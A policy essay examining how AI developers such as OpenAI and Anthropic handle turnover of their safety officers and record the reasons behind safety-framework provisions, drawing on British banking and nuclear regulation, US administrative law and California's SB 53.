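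The original intention behind a rule is a poor reason to keep it in any case. OpenAI (2023) called its first framework a beta and "a living document", so it intended people to change it. Evidence about AI models also goes out of date quickly. Someone who wrote a threshold in 2023 was guessing about systems that did not exist yet, and staff who have since tested those systems may know better.

The same audit that covers Fogbank also describes the opposite problem, a requirement that was remembered after it was no longer needed. While refurbishing another weapon, the B61 bomb, the nuclear agency tested it against all the original military requirements from the 1960s. A plastic part failed under certain conditions, so the agency spent $11 million trying and failing to develop a replacement. The military no longer used the bomb in those conditions. The military should have reviewed the requirement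 in 2001 or 2002, but it took two more years to tell the agency that the requirement was unnecessary and another two to change it. The agency could then use the original plastic.

To an engineer reading the old specifications, the B61 requirement and the Fogbank impurity might have looked like similar unexplained leftovers from an earlier generation, but only the impurity mattered. The agency learned that the impurity mattered when its batches failed, and that the requirement didn't when the military explained how it would use the bomb. Heron's developer would have neither kind of evidence if it cut the outside test to ten days. Most models would have no serious flaw that took 22 days to find, so the shorter test could look as good as the old one for years.

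## How much should depend on one safety officer, and who takes over?

One person can reasonably be accountable for applying a safety framework, as long as others know the work well enough to take over. OpenAI and Anthropic have both replaced people in their main safety posts, but the governance rules in their frameworks don't name a deputy or require a handover. OpenAI has especially needed a deputy or a handover, because none of its three heads of preparedness stayed a year.

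### How long OpenAI's heads of preparedness lasted

| Head of preparedness | Period | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | About October 2023 to July 2024 | 9 |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, at first with Lilian Weng | July 2024 to March 2025 | 8 |
| Nobody | March 2025 to February 2026 | About 10 |
| Dylan Scandinaro | February to July 2026 | Just under 6 |
| Nobody publicly known | Since the end of July 2026 | 4 so far |

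The three heads stayed in the job for just under eight months on average, about half the sixteen months between OpenAI's first framework and its second. The second was almost twenty months old by early December 2026. So no head has seen OpenAI adopt a version, watched how it worked in practice, and stayed until the company replaced it.

Anthropic, by contrast, has revised its policy eight times but changed its officer only once. Sam McCandlish was its Responsible Scaling Officer for about 13 months, and Jared Kaplan has held the post for nearly 26 months, assuming he still holds it.

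OpenAI's preparedness work continued during the ten months it had no head of preparedness. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams had taken over the work, with separate teams for capabilities, evaluations and safeguards. During the gap, OpenAI strengthened its protections against biological misuse and published its research on fine-tuning gpt-oss for dangerous tasks.

OpenAI still decided it wanted one person in charge again. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) describes a job with a base salary of $550,000 plus equity. The new head would develop threat models, run tests, set risk thresholds and determine when a model needed more safeguards. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group had a say in most of this work, so one person would have a large part in what OpenAI had spread across a committee and several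 teams.

At least one piece of work was late. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a Critical level. When Astra reached that level on 1 September 2026, the April 2025 text was still in force. OpenAI had announced a rewrite two weeks earlier but had not finished it. The post of head of preparedness had been empty for about two-thirds of the time between April 2025 and September 2026.

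The vacancy may not be the reason. The advisory group was responsible for overseeing the framework, and it had a leader for most of that time. OpenAI had also said it expected to make the update, without promising to, and it may have been surprised by how quickly Astra improved. But the pattern makes sense because someone will chase a missing safety test that is holding up a launch, while revising the framework is easier to neglect if no launch depends on it and it is nobody's main responsibility.

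### Three ways to divide the job

| Design | Who can stop a release? | Who has the whole picture? | What happens when that person leaves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One named officer (Anthropic) | The officer and the chief executive decide together, with no rule for disagreements | The officer | Anthropic must keep the post, but has set no deadline for filling it |
| Committee with a rotating chair (OpenAI, 2025) | The chief executive, after the committee's advice | The committee, and in practice its chair | The other members stay, and leadership appoints a new chair |
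| Separate subjects under one head (OpenAI, 2026) | Apparently still the chief executive | The head of safety | The subject leaders carry on, but nobody combines their findings |

In all three designs a board can also step in.

Anthropic would find a vacancy hard to ignore, because its safety officer has to approve a Risk Report every three to six months and an empty post would soon delay a report. OpenAI could leave its preparedness job vacant for ten months without breaking its framework, which did not mention the job. But a deadline might push Anthropic to appoint whoever is available.

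Anthropic has also made itself slightly less dependent on the officer. Under version 2.2 of its policy, staff reported violations mainly to the officer, who had to alert the board to serious ones. Under version 3.4, staff can report to at least one executive who does not answer to the officer, and the company itself must alert the board. The board should therefore still hear about a serious violation even if the officer has just left or would rather keep it quiet.

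Two other changes went the opposite way. Both versions let the officer decide what the policy means when the wording is unclear. Under version 2.2, Anthropic also aimed to clear up any such ambiguity in the next update, but the governance section of version 3.4 no longer includes that aim. If the officer settles a question in a private message, the next officer may never learn that it came up. In version 2.2, Anthropic also promised exercises for emergencies such as a pause in training or a theft of model weights. The later governance section omits these exercises, which would be a good way for a possible successor to practice.

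A committee can depend on its chair almost as much as a company depends on a single safety officer. In 2025 the spokesperson described Sandhini Agarwal, who led OpenAI's advisory group, as "functionally heading up all of the governance work", including every judgment about which safeguards a model needed. The chair also makes any final decision the group needs and is supposed to coordinate with the company's leaders in an emergency. Having a group should still reduce the dependence on one person somewhat, since its members can remember what a departing chair knew.

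The spokesperson said that the group's leadership rotated in one-year terms. The framework sets one-year terms only for members and says that the chair's role is "expected to rotate". If Agarwal led the group until she left in July 2026, she held that role for about 17 months, longer than any head of preparedness lasted.

A strict one-year term would be short for this job. With sixteen months between frameworks, a chair who served twelve months would have a 75% chance of seeing a new version adopted (12 ÷ 16), and no chance of seeing two. Overlapping terms for members could make up for the chair's short term, though OpenAI's rules do not require them. If half the members changed every six months, half the group would always have at least six months' experience.

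OpenAI also removed an outside check on who takes over. In 2023, it said that its leadership would appoint the group's members and chair in consultation with the board. Under the 2025 version, leadership still appoints them, but the version leaves out the consultation. This commitment is weaker than before by the three tests, because it requires less, and the change makes it easier for a chief executive to replace a difficult chair with an agreeable one.

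The 2025 framework has the group oversee the rules "in partnership with the safety organization leader". That was presumably Johannes Heidecke, who announced his exit in the same month that Agarwal left. The company therefore lost both partners at almost the same time. If they had left further apart, the one who stayed could have briefed the other's successor. The group itself survived, and *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni from October 2026, addressed it as one of three bodies responsible for overseeing safety. OpenAI does not seem to have said who chairs it now.

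The work has been divided by subject since the summer of 2026. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reported that, to the site's knowledge, Scandinaro's move was the only change to the team. But the three subject leaders now bring their findings to Saachi Jain, who also runs the rest of safety.

Dividing the work among several leaders makes it more likely that someone will leave, but each departure does less damage. Suppose each safety leader has a 30% chance of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. A company with one officer then has a 30% chance of losing its expert. A company with three subject leaders has a 66% chance of losing at least one (1 − 0.7³), but less than a 3% chance of losing all three. The head they report to also has a 30% chance of leaving, and may be the only person who knows how a model's hacking skill affects the other risks.

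A regular written report would make that loss less serious. OpenAI's 2023 framework required one every month, but the 2025 governance rules do not mention monthly reports. They provide for reports on each release, which help judge that release but may not show a danger building up across several models.

None of the three designs covers important staff who lack a senior title. According to the letter, Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Jasmine Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, until the company dismissed them both. Wang had at least one co-leader who could presumably continue the work. It is not publicly known who took over from Korbak or what METR had to explain again.

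### What British banks and nuclear sites must do

Britain has required banks to plan for such handovers since March 2016, when its Senior Managers Regime took effect. Regulators must approve a bank's most senior managers, including its chief risk officer, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. When someone new takes over, the bank must take all reasonable steps to give that person the information they could reasonably expect to need. The Financial Conduct Authority advises banks to include opinions and judgments as well as facts, and a view of which problems are most urgent.

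The duty falls on the bank, so it still applies if the previous manager has died, been dismissed or refuses to help. That would matter for a company like OpenAI, which had a ten-month gap between Candela and Scandinaro. Candela stayed at the company for at least most of that time, and SiliconANGLE reported that he had moved to lead recruiting. Scandinaro could perhaps have asked him questions, but a new head doesn't always know what to ask.

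Under the regime, a bank should also normally give each key responsibility to a single manager. If two people share one, each is answerable for all of it. By that standard, OpenAI could divide its testing by subject, but Jain would still be answerable for all the testing. The Next Web similarly said that regulators, reporters and staff could hold the old Preparedness team responsible for a decision afterwards.

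Licence Condition 36 requires operators of British nuclear sites to control any change to their organizational structure or resources that might affect safety. They must classify each change by its importance to safety and justify it in writing. The Office for Nuclear Regulation can order an operator to halt a change, and the operator then needs its consent to resume.

A rule like this would have required OpenAI to write an assessment before it merged safety into research in July 2026, covering, for example, who would tell the board if a research executive and a safety evaluator disagreed. OpenAI may have considered this privately. BP had a policy on assessing reorganizations, but its managers generally ignored it before the Texas City explosion. The British rule is more likely to work because somebody outside the company can stop the change.

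However, OpenAI reorganizes far more often than a nuclear site does. If it had to justify every new reporting line, it would either stop making useful changes or produce many hasty assessments. It would probably be enough to require a justification only for changes to who judges a model's risk, who can delay its release, and whom those people report to.

### Do banks with stronger risk officers take less risk?

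The best-known evidence that a risk officer's position matters comes from American banking. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) studied about 70 of the largest listed companies that own American banks, using data from 1995 to 2010. It scored each company on the strength of its risk management. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and if the officer's pay was high relative to the chief executive's. The score also reflected how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience.

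Ellul and Yerramilli then compared these scores with what they call tail risk, a bank's average loss in share value on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

A cautious bank might be more likely both to appoint a powerful risk officer and to avoid risky loans. The researchers partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between banks. It doesn't remove the effect of a new chief executive who promotes the risk officer and cuts back on lending in the same year.

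The study supports giving a risk officer high rank and pay, but it doesn't show whether one officer is better than a committee, because its score combined the two. It also didn't measure what happened when an officer left. Researchers couldn't yet repeat it for AI companies, because there are too few of them and no disasters to count.

### Entrenchment, paperwork and personal standing

An officer who stays for many years may defend old thresholds out of habit, and colleagues may stop questioning them. This is more likely at Anthropic, where the officer is a co-founder, than at OpenAI, where the problem has been officers leaving after short stays. OpenAI's one-year terms guard against entrenchment but make members depend on executives for reappointment.

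A three-year term without reappointment would avoid both problems. It would also be long enough to cover two of OpenAI's sixteen-month intervals between frameworks. The company would sometimes lose a good officer too early, though it could keep that person on as an adviser. A term limit can't make anyone stay, so it would not have prevented Candela's return to coding.

A departing officer can also satisfy a handover rule by writing eighty pages that nobody reads. Heron's developer could test a handover by giving the new committee chair the raw results of an old borderline case, with the committee's decision removed. If the new chair would have released a model that the old chair held back, the two could discuss that specific disagreement, and the new chair might be right. The old chair has to be available for this, which is another reason to let their terms overlap by a few weeks.

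An officer's personal standing is the hardest thing to pass on to a successor. The former OpenAI employee who said that Mądry was for a time the only empowered person in a safety role was describing him rather than his post. Candela received the same title, but it is unclear whether he had the same influence. The drop in influence would be larger after Kaplan, because he shares control of Anthropic with the other founders and the next officer may be an ordinary employee.

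A company can partly compensate by giving the post itself more power. The next officer can inherit the rank and pay that Ellul and Yerramilli measured, as well as a right to speak to the board without the chief executive present. A written rule that a release needs the officer's consent would help most, because a new officer could then delay a model without first having to persuade a founder. Anthropic's policy comes close to this, but the outcome of a disagreement with the chief executive would probably still depend on the officer's standing.

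## How can the reasons behind a safety policy be kept on record?

When a developer adopts an important provision of its safety policy, it can write about a page explaining the reasons for it, and require anyone who later wants to change the provision to respond to those reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish parts of such a record. Outsiders can often find out why the companies changed a danger threshold, but it is harder to find out why OpenAI dropped some of its testing procedures or why Anthropic made the smaller deletions in its 2026 rewrite.

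### What an outsider can find today

The table covers eight provisions that the two companies dropped or downgraded.

| Provision | Why the company adopted it | Why it went |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: persuasion | Explained in the 2023 framework | Explained in 2025, without answering the 2023 reason |
| OpenAI: self-copying | Explained in 2023 | Explained in 2025 |
| OpenAI: nuclear and radiological weapons | Explained in 2023 together with other weapons | Explained in detail in 2025 |
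| OpenAI: tests of fine-tuned versions | Explained briefly in 2023 | Not explained |
| Anthropic: self-copying as an automatic trigger | Explained in the 2024 change log | Explained there too, without evidence |
| Anthropic: promise to pause | Explained in the 2026 announcement | Explained there at length |
| Anthropic: threshold for entry-level AI research | Explained in 2024, for AI research in general | Not explained |
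| Anthropic: nuclear and radiological weapons | Not in the change log | Not explained |

OpenAI made a good start by printing a "rationale for threshold" beside every risk level in its first framework. One rationale explains why OpenAI decided against including the discovery of software flaws in its lowest hacking level. OpenAI thought the harm came from building and using an attack, not from finding the flaw. A later team that had seen Astra find unreported flaws would know which assumption to reconsider.

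When OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to its list of research topics in 2025, it explained that building one takes classified knowledge and materials that are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the danger outside a classified setting. Because OpenAI gave its reasons, readers can dispute them. When Anthropic dropped nuclear weapons from its policy in 2026, it mentioned the change in neither its change log nor its announcement. Anthropic may have had the same reasons as OpenAI, but outsiders can only guess.

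Anthropic gave a better explanation of its decision on self-copying. In its change log, it says it had chosen this ability so that it would have some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer thought the ability required stricter safeguards. This explains both the original choice and the change, but not what the company had learned in between.

Anthropic's policy only requires it to record the differences between versions, but it usually adds reasons. For the April 2026 revision, Anthropic said it wanted to prevent people from misreading "doubling the rate of progress" as doubling researchers' productivity, which is a much lower bar. But the change log's entry for version 3.0, the biggest revision, is two sentences long and mainly links to the announcement. Holden Karnofsky's signed post adds the view of the person who led that rewrite, which companies rarely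 publish.

Announcements are a weaker record because companies write them to present a revision in a good light. In its announcement, OpenAI called its 2025 changes "targeted improvements" and did not mention that it had dropped the tests of fine-tuned models or given safety drills a lower priority. The framework's change log does at least list the change to the drills.

Anthropic has a better method for the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. An archive on its website, *Previous goals*, keeps the original wording of each goal that the company has completed or meaningfully changed. The entry on finding jailbreaks gives the date Anthropic set the goal (19 February 2026), the target date (1 January 2027), and the dates when the company completed it and removed it from the Roadmap. It also gives the reason for the goal, which was that Anthropic might in future have to stop more sophisticated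 attackers. Because the reason was part of the goal's text, keeping the original wording preserved it.

Completed goals are easy to archive, but the archive will be most useful if Anthropic someday has to explain that it weakened a goal because it couldn't carry it out. The company says it will try not to make goals less ambitious "because we simply can't execute."

### How programmers, regulators and nuclear engineers do it

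Programmers often inherit code whose authors have left. In 2011 the software engineer Michael Nygard proposed a simple remedy, the architecture decision record:

1. When a team makes an important choice, someone writes a page or two on the circumstances, the decision and its consequences, including the bad ones.
2. The team stores the record with the code, under a number that it never reuses.
3. If the team later reverses the decision, it writes a new record and marks the old one "superseded", but keeps it.

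Nygard argued that newcomers who don't know the reason for a decision can only blindly accept it or blindly change it. The same is true of someone who inherits a safety framework without knowing the reasons behind it.

US law requires federal agencies to explain the rules they make. An agency usually publishes a proposed rule, takes comments from the public, and then publishes the final rule with a "concise general statement" of its "basis and purpose". If somebody sues, the court judges the rule by the reasons the agency gave at the time, not by reasons its lawyers come up with later. This principle comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943).

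In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Federal Communications Commission had adequately explained a change of policy. The commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, then decided that even one could be indecent. Under the ruling, an agency must show that it knows it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one, but it need not prove that these are better than the old reasons. It must explain itself more fully if the new policy contradicts facts the agency had earlier relied on, or if people have come to depend on the old policy.

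No court would apply these tests to a voluntary AI framework, but they are useful for judging one. OpenAI's removal of the fine-tuning tests would fail them because the company did not acknowledge it. Its removal of persuasion would probably fail too, because OpenAI never explained why it no longer believed what it had written about controlling nation-states. Anthropic acknowledged that it was dropping its promise to pause and gave serious reasons. The dispute is about whether it said enough to the people who had relied on that promise.

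Nuclear engineers keep a record called the design basis, which states what each important part of a plant has to do and within what limits. When the operator of an American plant wants to change something, its engineers compare the change with the design basis, using eight questions set by the regulator. One is whether the change would cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency of an accident. If any answer is yes, the operator needs the regulator's approval first. Otherwise it can go ahead, but it must write down why approval was unnecessary and keep that evaluation until the plant's license ends.

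This system works only if the operator still has the records. In the 1980s, inspectors found that some operators could not produce the records for their plants, and operators began expensive projects to reconstruct them. An AI company could avoid this by writing down the reasons for its safety policy while the people who know them still work there.

Nuclear regulation also has a useful answer to the worry that an explanation will turn into another promise. Operators submit a summary of the reasons for their operating limits, but this summary is legally separate from the limits themselves. (The regulation exempts administrative rules from this requirement. An AI company should not copy that exemption, since the tests OpenAI dropped without explanation were a procedure.)

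### What the law requires

California's SB 53 comes closest to requiring a record of the reasons behind a safety policy. It applies in full to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a company that makes a material change to its safety framework must publish the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days." National Law Review mentions only the duty to update the framework within 30 days and omits the more important requirement to justify the change.

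AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, an entry in a database of AI laws, notes that the law creates civil penalties. But the law does not specify how detailed a company's justification for a change must be, so a sentence or two might be enough, and it does not require the company to explain why it had adopted the old provision. The new version could also be in force for weeks before the public sees it, whereas Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

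A bigger limitation is that the duty may apply only to the companies' separate legal documents, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, and not to the policies people care most about. If so, OpenAI could weaken its Preparedness Framework, or Anthropic its Responsible Scaling Policy, without having to justify the change under SB 53.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, required developers to republish their safety protocols after a material change but not to give reasons. Later amendments brought the law close to California's, so it will probably also require a justification when it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

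Developers can choose to sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Each time signatories update their safety framework, they must include a change log that describes "how and why" they changed it, with a version number and a date. They must then give the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. They don't have to publish the full document, so the public may not see the reasons given to the AI Office.

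### A record for the thirty-day rule

Heron's developer could record the reasons for its thirty days of outside testing as briefly as this:

A developer can keep a record of the reasons for each rule in its safety policy and the conditions for changing it. Suppose a rule in force requires thirty days of outside testing, to reduce the risk that someone gets around the safeguards after release and obtains help with a biological weapon. As evidence, the developer records that four testers attacked its previous model for forty days and found eight minor flaws in the first nine days and one serious flaw on day 22, and it notes that the full report is in the restricted archive. It rejected a ten-day period because the testers would have missed the serious flaw. It also rejected testing until the laboratory is confident, because it pays the laboratory and might press it to be confident early. The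 developer lists its assumptions that the laboratory will use about four testers and that serious flaws in future models will be about as hard to find as this one. It may shorten the period if the laboratory finds all of ten flaws planted in a test model within the shorter time, and it will lengthen the period if anyone finds a serious flaw after release that the laboratory missed. The record also includes the dissent of one member who wanted sixty days, because a single late flaw is poor evidence of how late the next one will be.

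Two years later, everyone who wrote this has left. A new head of evaluations wants to cut the test from thirty days to ten because the laboratory now uses twelve testers instead of four, so the total work would still be 120 person-days. Record 14 supports part of this argument, since the rule assumed four testers, but it also gives a condition that the proposal has to meet.

The company therefore plants ten flaws in a test model. The laboratory finds nine within ten days but takes fourteen to find the last, because the attack that exposes it works only from accounts at least twelve days old. Adding testers would not shorten this wait. The head of evaluations changes the proposal to fifteen days, and the board approves it.

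The company then marks Record 14 as superseded and writes a new record that contains the results and the old dissent. The experiment only partly addresses the dissent, because somebody at the company already knew about every planted flaw.

A laboratory that misses a fifth of planted flaws would have a 51% chance of finding every flaw in a set of three (0.8³), but only an 11% chance in a set of ten (0.8¹⁰). If Record 14 had required only three, the new team could have met the condition largely by luck.

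The rule as written is now weaker, because it requires fewer days. But an outsider who reads both records can see what the company gave up, what it learned before doing so, and which objection remains. Written conditions also make it easier to remove a rule that no longer serves its purpose, since the people who want to drop it know what they have to show. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says it should be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", and conditions like these would help with that while still allowing the policy to change.

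### What it would cost

A candid record can hurt a company in court. If someone used Heron to make a weapon, the victims' lawyers could demand Record 14 and point out that a committee member had wanted sixty days. Government agencies can often keep their internal debates confidential, but companies have no general protection of that kind. They could have lawyers supervise the records and claim legal privilege, but this would limit who could read them and might exclude the next head of evaluations.

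This is probably the most serious objection, because companies would likely leave dissent out of the record. A company could reduce the problem by recording each argument without naming the person who made it. The record might also help the company's defense by showing that it had considered the danger and had evidence for its choice. But its lawyers may still prefer that it write nothing.

Sensitive details are easier to handle. A description of the flaw from day 22 would help attackers, so the laboratory could publish only that it found a serious flaw late in the test. SB 53 allows developers to remove details for reasons such as public safety, as long as they keep the full text for five years and, where possible, describe what they removed. Anthropic already publishes a redacted Roadmap and gives the complete one to its board, its trustees and all full-time employees.

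It is harder to stop people from coming up with reasons afterwards. Anthropic's fullest account of why it made its 2023 commitments appeared in the post that replaced them. That account may be accurate, but the company had an interest in remembering aims that the new policy could still serve. A record written in 2023 would have let readers check it. OpenAI likewise explained its old monitoring priorities in August 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. If it had published them earlier, outsiders could have questioned them while that was still useful.

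Finally, people may not read the records. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* is a review of the second framework by someone who had reread an old analysis of the first, but a busy employee with a launch date may not take the trouble. Heron's developer could refuse to consider any amendment that doesn't quote the existing record and respond to it, much as a nuclear engineer has to consult the design basis before changing a valve.

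The company could also keep the number of records small. If a framework has twenty thresholds, fixed numbers and waivers in total, and each record takes half a day, one person could write all of them in two working weeks. The company could skip records for minor wording changes, but it would have to watch for changes wrongly called minor, such as a footnote that alters which employees a security standard covers.
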